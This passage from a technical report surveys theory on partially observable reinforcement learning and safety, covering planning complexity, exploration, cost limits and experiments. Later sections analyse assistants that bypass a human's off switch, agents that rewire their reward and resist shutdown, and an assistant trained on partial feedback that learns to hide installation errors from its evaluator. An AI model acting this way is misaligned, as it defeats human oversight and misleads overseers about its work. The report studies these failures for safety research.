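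Limiting the policy makes planning somewhat easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* finds that choosing the best policy with a short description, over a finite run, is complete for NP<sup>PP</sup>, a class within PSPACE. The problem is still hard, since even calculating the expected reward of a given small policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE.

If the run has no fixed end, some planning questions are undecidable, meaning that no computer program can answer them correctly for every problem. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves this for the question of whether any plan succeeds with more than a given probability. It is also undecidable whether an infinite-horizon POMDP has a good enough policy. This is true for discounted reward, undiscounted reward, average reward and the avoidance of certain states. The longer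 version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, describes the conditions broadly as an agent acting for an infinite or indefinite time with only probabilistic information about the state.

The proof adapts a result about probabilistic finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and move at random between a few states, with probabilities that depend on the symbol. It is undecidable whether such a machine accepts some string with more than a given probability, because the strings can be arbitrarily long. An agent that observes nothing faces much the same problem as someone choosing the string, since it can only fix a sequence of actions in advance. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) shows that the problem remains undecidable even for one fixed machine with 11 states, where only the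 starting probabilities vary.

Discounting makes this problem much less serious. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a long enough finite plan approximates the discounted value arbitrarily closely. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, everything after step $n$ is worth at most $10 \times 0.9^n$, so a planner that stops after 66 steps loses less than 0.01. It can do this for any problem, given enough time. But it cannot always decide whether the best value is above a threshold or exactly equal to it, because no finite accuracy separates the two. Madani and colleagues extend their result to approximation, but the longer version of their paper restricts this extension to undiscounted objectives.

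The restriction matters for safety because a designer who wants to know the chance that an agent will ever enter a bad state usually does not want to discount later accidents. It is easier to check the stricter requirement that the agent can avoid the state with certainty, because this depends only on the agent's belief support, and a finite problem has finitely many belief supports.

Worst-case results of this kind show that no method is fast on every POMDP, but the POMDPs that engineers care about may not be among the hard ones. The hidden-hazard and tiger problems both have simple solutions, and *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) mentions successes in poker, StarCraft and some robotic tasks. A designer can also settle for a good policy instead of the best one.

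However, a policy with a near-optimal return can still be much less safe than the optimal one. The two-look rule in the hidden-hazard example comes within one point of the best possible return but has about four times as many violations as the optimal policy. A planner that guarantees only a return within one point of the optimum could choose either policy, so violations need a separate bound.

### Exploring without recognising new places

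An agent that does not know the rules of its environment has to explore, and if it observes the full state, it can track its exploration by counting. It records how often it has tried each action in each state and favors the actions with low counts. With 100 states and four actions, it keeps 400 counts. Once it has tried every action in every state often enough, it has little left to learn. Proofs that learning is efficient in small MDPs typically rest on this kind of argument.

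With hidden state, the agent cannot make that list. In the corridor, an agent that enters cell 4 for the first time after a hundred steps in cell 1 observes "plain", as it did on each of those steps. If it judges familiarity by counting observations, it will treat cell 4 as familiar.

Counting whole histories has the opposite problem. With four actions and two possible observations at each move ("plain" and "star"), there are up to $8^{10}$, or about a billion, possible histories after ten moves. Almost every history is therefore new, even when it ends in a place the agent knows well, so the counts no longer help the agent decide where to explore.

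Dangerous places cause a similar problem. After an accident, an agent that sees the full state could record that going south from cell 2 is dangerous and never do it again. An agent that sees only the observation does not know which plain cell to avoid.

Liu et al. describe an extreme case, a combination lock taken from earlier work by Krishnamurthy et al. and Jin et al. The environment has a good state and a bad state at each of $H$ steps, and the agent starts in the good one. At each step before the last, one secret action keeps the agent in the good state, and any other action sends it to the bad state for the rest of the episode. The observations are the same in both states until the final step, when the agent receives a reward of 1 if it is still in the good state and 0 otherwise.

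The agent learns only whether the whole sequence was right. With $A$ actions, any algorithm needs $A^{\Omega(H)}$ episodes, which is exponential in $H$, to have an even chance of finding a good policy. With four actions and ten secret choices, there are 1,048,576 possible sequences.

If the agent could see the state, it would notice each mistake at once and could find the secret actions one at a time. It would make at most three mistakes at each of the ten steps, so it would open the lock by the 31st episode. If ending in the bad state counted as a safety violation, this agent would commit at most 30 violations while learning, while an agent that couldn't see the state could commit hundreds of thousands.

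The lock is hard to learn, but anyone who knows the combination can operate it without observing anything. The complexity results about planning cover the opposite case, where the rules are known but choosing good actions is hard.

### When learning is efficient

The lock depends on observations that carry no information about the state. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition they call "weakly revealing". For each step $h$, they write the observation probabilities as a matrix $\mathbb{O}_h$ with a column for each state and a row for each observation. With $S$ states, the condition is

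$$\min_h \sigma_S(\mathbb{O}_h) \ge \alpha > 0$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the $S$th largest singular value, a measure of how far the columns are from being combinations of one another. If it is above zero, two different mixtures of states always produce different frequencies of observations, and the agent can tell them apart given enough data.

The sensor in the hidden-hazard example makes this concrete. If the agent received a reading at every step, the matrix would be

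$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0.15 \\ 0.15 & 0.85 \end{pmatrix}$$

with singular values 1 and 0.7, so $\alpha$ could be as high as 0.7. A sensor that is right 65 per cent of the time gives 0.3, and a coin toss gives 0.

At the other end, each observation may identify the state completely, as when a camera picture shows everything that matters. Researchers call this a block MDP. Liu and colleagues note that it is technically fully observable, although the agent still has to learn to interpret the picture.

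A single observation cannot reveal the state if there are more states than observations, as in the corridor, which has six cells and only four kinds of observation. Liu and colleagues therefore also let the next $m$ observations, together with the actions between them, reveal the state. In the corridor, two observations are enough. From cell 1, a step east or west never leads to the star. From cell 2, a step east leads to the star with probability 0.9 and a step west with probability 0.1, and from cell 4 these probabilities are reversed. These frequencies distinguish the three plain cells, and the agent can collect them without risking the hazard.

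That last point depends on the star. Without it, every cell in the upper row would look the same, and the agent could learn where it was only by risking a step into the lower row. The corridor could still be weakly revealing, because stepping into the hazard is an informative observation. The condition concerns what the agent can find out from its future observations, and it makes no difference whether the agent finds out by reading a sign or by having the accident. (Efroni and others study a different condition, under which the last few observations and actions determine the current state. That is closer to what a cautious agent needs, since the information arrives before it has to act.)

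Liu and colleagues propose optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE), an algorithm for weakly revealing POMDPs. It keeps a set of all the models that fit the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one. Before each episode, it picks the model that predicts the highest achievable return, plans an optimal policy for that model and follows it. If the return is as high as predicted, the policy is close to optimal, and if not, the new data help to rule the model out.

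Their main result bounds the regret, the total return lost compared with the best policy. When single observations are revealing, the regret over $K$ episodes is at most $\sqrt{K}$ times some logarithmic factors and a polynomial in $1/\alpha$ and the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, and the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy is polynomial instead of exponential.

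Learning takes more episodes as the observations become less informative, and Liu and colleagues prove that some of this increase is unavoidable. For some weakly revealing problems, any algorithm needs at least on the order of $1/(\alpha H)$ or $A^{H-1}$ episodes, whichever is smaller. If the agent needs $m$ steps of observations to distinguish the states, some problems require on the order of $A^{m-1}$ episodes, so a warning that arrives ten steps late may be almost as bad as no warning.

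None of this is a guarantee of safe learning. Regret counts a violation only by the return it loses. OMLE is also optimistic by design, so as long as the data allow a model in which the short route is nearly always clear, the algorithm will tend to try it. The version for delayed information goes further and takes random actions for the rest of an episode after following its policy for some number of steps. This is a good way to find out which hidden state the agent had reached, but in the corridor some of those actions would be steps south. (Guarantees for constrained POMDPs, which also limit the cost, rest on finite histories and further assumptions.)

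OMLE also needs an impractical amount of computation because it has to solve a planning problem over all the models in its set before each episode. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and say the same was true of every existing algorithm for large classes of POMDPs. They mention a planning method by Golowich and others that runs in nearly polynomial time under a very similar condition, but it assumes that the rules are known. Later in 2022, *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* studied how to learn without such computationally demanding planning steps.

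Some of the computational difficulty of learning POMDPs is probably unavoidable. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) lists several proofs that the problem is hard in general, all of which assume some version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held conjecture that certain standard logic problems take exponential time.

Recent theoretical work still focuses on finding classes of POMDPs that are easier than the general case. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that research has concentrated on settings where the observations contain enough information to recover the hidden state, at least approximately. *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) still gives weakly revealing POMDPs as its example of a class where learning is tractable. These theorems leave open the empirical question of whether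 a particular safety benchmark or real robot meets the condition, and with what $\alpha$.

### Learning the rules and looking at the present state

Full observability removes the need to explore to learn the present state, such as whether the hazard is there in the current episode. An agent may still have to explore to learn the rules, such as how often the hazard blocks the short route or what happens when the agent goes south from cell 2. Knowledge of the rules lasts as long as the rules stay the same, but knowledge of the present state goes out of date, so an agent that knows the rules of the hidden-hazard problem perfectly still has to look in every episode.

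An agent that always knows its state may still have to explore to learn how its environment works. In their survey, Kaelbling and colleagues use the example of a row of gambling machines with unknown chances of paying out. The environment has a single state, so the agent always knows its state, but it still has to decide whether to keep playing a machine that seems good or try one it knows less about. It therefore needs a belief about each machine's chance of paying out, though not about its own state. If it starts by treating all chances as equally likely, then after $w$ wins in $n$ pulls it should estimate a machine's chance at $(w+1)/(n+2)$.

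A fully observable benchmark can test whether an agent explores safely while learning the rules of its environment. In the island gridworld of Leike and colleagues, for instance, agents could see the whole map but still had to learn to keep out of the water. That benchmark cannot test whether an agent would stop and check for water it could not see.

Mathematically, the two activities are less distinct, because one can treat an unknown rule as a hidden part of the state that never changes. Suppose each episode uses one of several MDPs, chosen at random, and the agent is not told which. The whole problem is then a POMDP, even though the agent sees its position perfectly in each MDP. Liu and colleagues report that learning in such "latent MDPs" is also exponentially hard in the worst case, and that it becomes easier if the agent finds out at the end of each episode which MDP it was in. Designers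 of a training environment could often supply that information easily, even if the agent will not have it later.

*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) studies planning when an adversary chooses which of several possible environments the agent faces. For some classes of POMDP, choosing the environment at random gives another POMDP of the same class, and the paper uses this property to determine how hard planning is. Classes without this property need separate treatment, and the paper proves hardness results for several problems in which the environments differ in what the agent observes.

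In practice, an agent often has to do both at once, and hidden state can make learning the rules dangerous. Suppose the agent in the hidden-hazard example does not know how accurate its sensor is. It can look twice in many episodes and record how often the two readings match, which will be 74.5 per cent of the time. But a sensor that was wrong 85 per cent of the time would give matching readings just as often, and since the hazard is there in half of the episodes, the two sensors would also give "safe" equally often. However many times the agent looks, it cannot tell from the readings alone whether "safe" means safe. To find out, it has to be told by someone else or take the short route.

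## Safety proofs extended to hidden information

Many proofs about how agents behave assume that someone observes the full state. One way to check whether such a result still holds under partial observability is to try proving it without that assumption. Usually one step of the original proof fails. Another argument can sometimes replace that step, but in other cases the conclusion has to change.

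### What a capable agent must know about its world

Richens, Everitt and Abel proved in 2025 that an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals must have learned how its environment works. An observer can reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities just by giving the agent goals and recording its choices. This could help with safety by revealing what the agent expects its actions to do. The proof assumed that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions.

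The environments in question have finitely many states and some route from every state to every other. A goal is a sequence of events, such as "visit the door and push it, then find it open", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the length of the longest sequence. An agent is δ-optimal at some depth if, for every goal of that depth and from every starting state, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Cifuentes restates the original result as Theorem 1. If a deterministic agent is δ-optimal at depth $n$, an observer can find an estimate $\hat P$ of any transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ with

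$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose a door opens on 35 per cent of pushes and then swings shut. The observer lets the agent choose between two goals by its first action. If it starts with $a$, the door has to open at most $k$ times in 20 pushes. If it starts with $b$, the door has to open more than $k$ times. The first action has no other effect, so it shows which result the agent considers more likely. The probability of at most six openings is 0.417, and the probability of at most seven is 0.601. An optimal agent therefore starts with $b$ for every $k$ up to 6 and with $a$ from 7 on. The observer divides 6, the largest $k$ for which the agent starts with $b$, by 20 and estimates the door's probability of opening as 0.30.

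This works only if nothing but the door affects the agent's chance of success. In the original proof, the agent walks straight back to the door after each push, so it always completes its 20 pushes. An agent that cannot see where it is may not be able to do this, so Cifuentes replaces the direct walk with random movement. Every state can be reached from every other, so an agent that moves at random will eventually return to the door and push it, and the goal sets no deadline. The best possible chance of success is therefore the same as in the original proof, and the first action is just as informative.

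Theorem 3 states that, under partial observability, the observer can estimate the probabilities as accurately as for a randomising agent with full sight. If the agent is δ-optimal at depth $2n+1$, with δ below 1/2, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{n}L} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For the door, with 20 pushes and δ = 0.2, the original theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.12, and the new one guarantees at most 0.23. The difference comes entirely from allowing the agent to randomise, not from hiding the state.

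Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive because the theorem applies even when every state looks the same. It applies because the goals still refer to true states. An agent can achieve such a goal without ever finding out, but to choose well between $a$ and $b$ it has to know the probabilities. If the goals referred only to observations, and all the observations were identical, an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the door. The result is about knowledge of the rules, so an agent that provably knows how often a step south ends in the hazard may still not know that it is standing next to one.

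It also matters that the goals have no deadline. An agent that moves left or right at random needs 9,900 steps on average to cross a corridor of 100 cells, while one that walks straight needs 99. Cifuentes notes that the theorem might be false if goals included a penalty for time.

The old and new theorems both assume that every state can be reached from every other. This is probably their most serious restriction for safety, because it rules out permanent accidents. A hazard that ends the run, like the one in the corridor, violates this assumption, and random wandering would then be a bad way to reach anything.

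### Cost limits with a short memory

A common way to learn in a constrained MDP is to improve the policy on reward minus a weight times cost. The algorithm raises the weight when the current policy exceeds the cost limit and lowers it when the policy is within the limit. Averaged over $K$ rounds, the lost reward and the excess cost both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. When the state is hidden, the best policy may depend on the entire history, and no algorithm can store a table of histories that grow without end.

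Zaccaria and colleagues extend the guarantee by using only recent history. They define a superstate as the last $l+1$ observations and the $l$ actions between them, and treat it as the state of an ordinary constrained MDP. For each superstate they compute a belief, starting from the initial distribution and updating only on the observations and actions in that superstate. They then average the rewards, the costs and the probabilities of each next observation over this belief. Their 7×7 grid has five possible observations and four actions, so $l = 4$ gives $5^5 \times 4^4 = 800{,}000$ full-length superstates.

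The window belief is slightly wrong because it ignores everything that happened before. To limit the error, Zaccaria and colleagues assume filter stability. Take two histories $h$ and $h'$ that lead to different beliefs, and add the same action and observation to both. The beliefs must then move closer together by at least a fixed factor:

$$\lVert b^{h,a,o} - b^{h',a,o} \rVert \le (1-\kappa)\,\lVert b^{h} - b^{h'} \rVert, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

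Here the double bars denote total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs give to any set of states. After $l$ steps, the window belief is within $(1-\kappa)^l$ of the full one. If rewards and costs per step lie between 0 and 1, the expected return and the expected cost of a window policy each differ from their true values by at most

$$\delta(l) = \frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

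Filter stability is a strong assumption, and it does not hold in the hidden-hazard example. The agent assigns the hazard a probability of 0.15 after one "safe" reading and 0.03 after two. If the next reading is a warning, these rise to 0.5 and 0.15, so the gap grows from 0.12 to 0.35. Old readings stay relevant because the hazard remains in place for the whole episode. The assumption holds more easily when the state keeps changing at random and each observation carries little information by comparison. A short memory therefore suits a randomly moving obstacle better than a fixed pit.

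Cutting the history also changes which policies count as safe. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, $\kappa = 0.5$ and the limit on expected cost is 1. With $l = 10$, the possible error is about 0.2. A policy with an expected cost of 0.95 in the window model looks safe, but its true expected cost may be 1.15. A policy with an expected cost of 1.1 in the model looks unsafe but may be within the limit. An algorithm that searches only among policies that look safe may therefore include unsafe policies and exclude safe ones.

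The remedy is to tighten the limit in the model by the size of the error, here to 0.8. Every policy that meets the tighter limit also meets the real one. This may rule out the best policies, or even all policies, so Zaccaria and colleagues also assume that some policy stays below the real limit by a margin $\xi$. With the tightened limit, they need $\xi$ to be more than twice the error. The best reward in the model then falls short of the true best by at most

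$$\delta(l) + \frac{2\delta(l)}{(1-\gamma)\,(\xi - 2\delta(l))}$$

With $\xi = 0.5$ and $l = 10$, the bound is about 36. No policy can earn more than 10 in total, so the bound gives no useful guarantee on reward, although the limit on cost is still guaranteed. With $l = 15$ the bound falls to 0.26, but five observations and four actions then produce more than $10^{20}$ windows. These are worst-case figures, and in the 7×7 grid a window of five labels was enough to recover most of the return.

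The final guarantee for the learning algorithm adds two further errors, one from estimating values from data and one from stopping after $K$ rounds. It is also an average over all the policies tried during training. If half of them cost 2 and the other half cost nothing, the average meets a limit of 1, even though every second policy broke it. Zaccaria and colleagues say plainly that they guarantee neither the safety of each round nor the performance of the last policy. (Shields, components that remove dangerous actions before the agent chooses, aim at stricter guarantees.)

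### The off-switch game

So far in this report, only the agent has lacked information. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game, a mathematical model of an assistant that can stop a human from switching it off. An assistant considering an action can disable its off switch and act, switch itself off, or wait and let the human either allow the action or switch it off. Both players receive the same payoff, which is $u$ if the action goes ahead and 0 if it does not. The human knows $u$, but the assistant is unsure of it because it does not know what the human wants.

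If the human is rational, waiting is always at least as good as deciding alone:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[u],\,0)$$

For instance, if $u$ is equally likely to be 5 or −3, the assistant's payoff averages 1 if it acts, 0 if it switches off, and 2.5 if it waits, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. This uncertainty gives the assistant a reason to leave the off switch alone.

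The argument needs the human to know everything relevant that the assistant knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and give each player a separate observation. In their File Deletion Game, a human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on just one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

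| Human's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide from her version alone. On 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On 2.0 it is worth 2, so she allows it. The overall average is 1.

With legacy code, however, she makes the wrong decision both times, stopping code that would have earned 3 on 1.0 and allowing code that loses 1 on 2.0. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal pair of policies. The assistant therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational and both players want the same thing.

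The original result did not depend on full observability. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait in optimal play if its observation adds nothing to the human's, even when neither knows the full state. If the human's observation adds nothing to the assistant's, the assistant never needs to wait. The difficult cases are those in which each knows something the other does not.

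Giving the human more information does not always make the assistant wait more often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, the players can stop the one disastrous combination and allow the rest, which raises the best payoff to 4/3. To achieve this, the assistant has to run one of the two types of code without asking.

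Communication can help. If the assistant in the File Deletion Game could report the type of code, the human would have all the facts. She would run the code only in the two good cases, for an average of 2, and the assistant could always wait. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the assistant can always wait when it has enough messages to report everything it observes.

Too few messages can have the opposite effect. In their example game, the assistant observes $A_1$, $A_2$ or $A_3$ and the human observes $B_1$, $B_2$, $B_3$ or $B_4$. Each of the human's observations has probability 1/4. The payoffs in the table are already multiplied by the probability of the assistant's observation, so the average payoff is the sum of the cells in which the action goes ahead, divided by four.

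| Human observes | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | $A_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B_1$ | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| $B_2$ | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| $B_3$ | −10 | −10 | +1 |
| $B_4$ | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Without messages, the assistant should always wait. The human then allows the action only in $B_4$, for an average of 30/4. With two messages, the assistant can tell her whether it has observed $A_1$ or $A_2$, and act without her approval when it observes $A_3$. She allows the action in two cases for each message, and the average rises to (15 + 15 + 9)/4 = 39/4. The assistant now waits only when it observes $A_1$ or $A_2$, and these observations can be arbitrarily rare.

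Garber and colleagues conclude that the extra message makes the assistant wait less, but with these exact payoffs, a policy that always waits ties with theirs. The assistant can send one message for $A_1$ and the other for both $A_2$ and $A_3$. The human then allows the action in $B_1$ and $B_4$ after the first message and in $B_2$ and $B_4$ after the second, which also gives 39/4. The example supports their conclusion if the +1 in the table becomes +1.5, because acting alone on $A_3$ then earns 39.5/4 and beats always waiting, while always waiting is still best without messages. With a third message, the assistant can report everything and always wait again.

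In all these examples, the assistant avoids the off switch because doing so gives the human a higher payoff. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may omit some of what the human cares about, in which case an assistant that acts alone is a real concern. Their model also covers only one round and assumes human feedback is free, and they leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

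### An impossibility result stated for POMDPs

A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown. Soares and colleagues proposed five criteria for corrigibility in 2015. The agent should shut down when asked, not prevent people from asking, not try to cause its own shutdown, build only agents that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. Nayebi (2025) states in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no single reward function can meet all five criteria across a certain class of POMDPs.

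That class has three features. The action OFF leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. The action REWIRE replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest normal reward. Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

Suppose that working gives a reward of 1 per step, REWIRE sets the reward on every later step to 3, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Working forever is worth 10, OFF is worth 0, and REWIRE is worth 27 even if the REWIRE step itself gives no reward, so the agent tampers with its reward.

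If REWIRE is removed, the agent still prefers work to OFF. The designer could fix that with a penalty of 2 for every step the agent works after someone presses the shutdown button. Each such step would then pay −1 and carrying on for ever would be worth −10, so the agent would obey, although it would still gain by keeping people away from the button. REWIRE undoes even this fix, because it replaces the penalty along with everything else. (For a very short-sighted agent, "more than twice" may not be enough. With $\gamma = 0.4$ and a new reward of 2.1, REWIRE is worth 1.4 and work 1.67.)

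The catastrophic states have a similar role. Because they give a positive reward, an agent in one of them has no reason to switch itself off. If their reward were low enough, the agent would have a reason to choose OFF.

Nothing in this example depends on what the agent observes. An MDP is a POMDP whose observations reveal the state, so the same agent would tamper with its reward under full observability. The tampering arises mainly because the agent can overwrite its reward. The result still holds when the state is hidden, but it does not show that hidden state causes the problem.

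Nayebi proposes to avoid the result by giving the assistant five separate utilities: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Nayebi sets the weights so far apart that the task can never outweigh the safety terms, and proves that such an assistant always waits in a one-round version of Garber and colleagues' game, regardless of what each player knows. Always waiting would lower the average payoff in the File Deletion Game from 7/4 to 1. But Nayebi's version also lets the assistant send truthful messages, so it could report the type of code and the players could earn 2.

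This avoids the problem only to a limited extent, because the weighted utilities still add up to one number and the one-round game has no REWIRE action. The assistant waits because the first utility directly rewards waiting.

Nayebi also gives a version for many rounds, but its conditions are very demanding. Each safety margin has to exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of the weights (with the task's weight multiplied by its maximum payoff). The margin for avoiding irreversible effects can't exceed that term's own weight, which is the smallest of the four safety weights. The sum is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. The theorem therefore covers only agents that give almost no weight to anything beyond the present step, whereas $\gamma = 0.9$ or higher is common in reinforcement learning.

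### Human feedback from partial observations

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it can be the human alone who lacks information. The original result, by Skalse and colleagues, assumes that the human sees everything. She compares two sequences of states, $s$ and $s'$, with true returns $G(s)$ and $G(s')$, and prefers the first with probability

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (G(s) - G(s'))}}$$

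where $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better one. Given enough comparisons, one can work backwards from the probabilities to the differences in return. That determines $G$ up to a constant, which makes no difference to the best policy.

Lang and colleagues apply the same formula to the returns the human expects from what she has observed. The return function recovered by working backwards is then $G_{obs}$, the return as it appears to her. Training therefore maximises the average apparent return $J_{obs}$ instead of the average true return $J$.

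For each sequence, the overestimation error is $\max(0, G_{obs} - G)$ and the underestimation error is $\max(0, G - G_{obs})$. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be their averages under a policy. Compared with a reference policy, here the truly optimal one, a policy shows

- deceptive inflation if its $E^+$ and its $J_{obs}$ are both higher,
- overjustification if its $E^-$ and its $J$ are both lower.

The definitions explain why training on partial observations leads to deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. For any policy, $J_{obs} - J = E^+ - E^-$. Suppose training produces a policy that looks better than the optimal one but is worse. Its $J_{obs}$ is higher than the optimal policy's and its $J$ is lower, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be higher. This requires a higher $E^+$, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower $E^-$, which is overjustification.

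In Lang and colleagues' log example, an assistant has to install CUDA, a software package for graphics processors. It can skip the installation, attempt it with error messages visible, or attempt it with error messages suppressed. A successful installation produces the same log entry whether or not error messages are suppressed. If the log does not mention CUDA, the human assigns probability $p$ to the assistant having hidden a failure and $1-p$ to it having skipped the installation.

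In an invented example, a success is worth 6, an open failure −2, a hidden failure −4 and skipping 0. If half of all attempts succeed, an open attempt is worth 2 on average and a hidden one 1, so the assistant should install openly. But a silent log appears to the human to be worth $-4p$, so hidden attempts appear to be worth $3 - 2p$, which is more than 2 whenever $p$ is below 0.5. With $p = 0.25$, they appear to be worth 2.5, and training teaches the assistant to hide its errors. The human overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, so $E^+$ is 1.5 for hidden attempts and 0 for open ones, which makes hiding a case of deceptive inflation.

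A more suspicious human avoids this but can cause the other problem. Suppose that only one attempt in ten succeeds and that $p = 0.9$. An open attempt is then worth −1.2, so the assistant should skip the installation. But skipping leaves a silent log, which the human judges to be worth −3.6. The assistant learns to make open attempts that will probably fail, because the human rates an error message above a silent log. In this failure, called overjustification, the human no longer underestimates the assistant, but the result is worse.

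Lang and colleagues trained simulated assistants on their own version of this example, with different penalties and values of $p$. The assistants switched from hiding errors to installing openly at exactly the values the theory predicted.

A designer who knows what the human believes after each possible observation can sometimes recover the true return. Lang and colleagues write these beliefs as a matrix $\mathbf{B}$, which converts true returns into the returns the human expects. Some changes to the return function average to zero under $\mathbf{B}$ for every observation, so they don't affect the human's choices. But a return must also be a discounted sum of rewards for individual states, which rules out many of these changes. The human's choices determine the true return, up to a constant, exactly when this requirement rules out every nonzero change that averages to zero.

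The CUDA example fails this condition. If the human thinks that a reported success is equally likely to come from an open or a hidden attempt, her choices determine only their average value. Her feedback is consistent with a value of 6 for each, but also with −4 for an open success and 16 for a hidden one. An assistant that learned the second pair would hide its errors, even though the designer had modelled her beliefs perfectly.

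In a second example, which meets the condition, the assistant installs NumPy, a Python package. A successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant turns on a long log that the human would rather not read. If she tends to assume from silence that the assistant did nothing, ordinary training teaches it to produce the log. The true return can still be recovered, because the only change to the return that her choices cannot reveal is one that no assignment of rewards to states could produce.

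Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated human in four settings, two for each example. Ordinary training missed the best policy in all four, while training that accounted for the human's beliefs found it in three. They attribute one success, in the CUDA example, to luck, because the feedback there did not determine the return.

Nobody knows a real evaluator's beliefs exactly. If the condition holds, small errors in $\mathbf{B}$ cause only small errors in the recovered return, but if it fails, modeling her beliefs can produce a worse policy than ignoring them. Lang and colleagues therefore also suggest combining feedback from partial observations, which is easier to collect, with some feedback from full ones. In the CUDA example, a few comparisons in which the evaluator sees both the commands and the log would be enough to distinguish 6 and 6 from −4 and 16.

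## Experiments that change only what the agent sees

A proof applies to a benchmark only if the benchmark meets its conditions, and conditions such as filter stability are often hard to check. An experimenter can study a particular benchmark and learning method more directly by running the same experiment several times and changing only the agent's observations. The task, its rules, the reward and the learning algorithm stay the same, and every version gets an equal amount of tuning. Any difference in the results should then come from the difference in information.

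Safety Gym could use such a test, to find out how much of its cautious agents' lost return came from not knowing where the gremlins were heading. (In experiments of this kind only the agent lacks information. The experimenter counts rewards and accidents from the true state.)

### Forgetting and not knowing

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces POBAX, a collection of environments for comparing agents that have more or less information. The paper explains the idea with a one-player version of Battleship, in which the agent fires at grid cells to sink hidden ships. In the narrowest view, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. In the second, which the paper calls "perfect memory", it sees a chart of all its hits and misses so far. In the third, it also sees the ships.

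The perfect-memory agent does not know where the ships are either, but it cannot forget anything. The chart contains everything useful that an agent could have remembered from the narrow view. If $J$ is the average return with each view, the total gap therefore has two parts:

$$J_{\text{full}} - J_{\text{narrow}} = (J_{\text{full}} - J_{\text{perfect}}) + (J_{\text{perfect}} - J_{\text{narrow}})$$

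The first part is the loss from missing facts that no memory could recover, and the second is the loss from forgetting. A fourth agent gets the narrow view and has to learn what to remember, usually with a recurrent network, a neural network that passes a summary of the past from each step to the next. This agent should be judged by how much of the second loss it avoids, because even an agent with flawless memory would look deficient compared with the full-state agent.

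POBAX's version of Battleship has a 10×10 grid and four ships that cover 14 cells. The agent loses a point for every shot and gains 100 for sinking all the ships. An agent that sees the ships can finish in 14 shots and earn 86. One that fires at random without repeating a cell needs about 94 shots and earns about 6. An agent with the narrow view and perfect memory can score somewhere in between. Even without memory, an agent with the narrow view gets a little help from a record of its past shots, because the rules forbid firing at the same cell twice and the program removes illegal moves from its options.

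The hidden-hazard example, with a long route and a risky short one, splits up in the same way. Perfect memory there would mean keeping a running count of "safe" readings and warnings.

| What the agent has | Best average return | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only, no random choices | 30 | 0 |
| Latest reading only, random choices allowed | 31.3 | 3.3% |
| Running count of readings | 34.1 | 0.27% |
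| Full state | 38 | 0 |

The gap in return between the second row and the last is 6.7 points. Memory can recover 2.8 of them, and the other 3.9 are lost because the agent has to look for the hazard. The rows rank differently on violations. The running count prevents most of the accidents in the second row, but it leads to more than in the first row, where the agent has no memory, makes no random choices and always takes the long route. More information never lowers the best possible return, but an agent that maximises return may use the information to take more risks.

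Tao and colleagues call an environment memory improvable if agents with more state information do better in it, other factors being roughly equal. Without this performance gap, researchers cannot use the environment to judge how good an agent's memory is. The gap may be missing because the hidden information hardly matters or because something else is holding all the agents back.

### What POBAX tested

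Tao and colleagues distinguish eight ways in which an environment can hide its state:

- Noise distorts the agent's readings.
- Walls, objects or distance block its view.
- It has to keep track of objects whose condition it cannot currently see.
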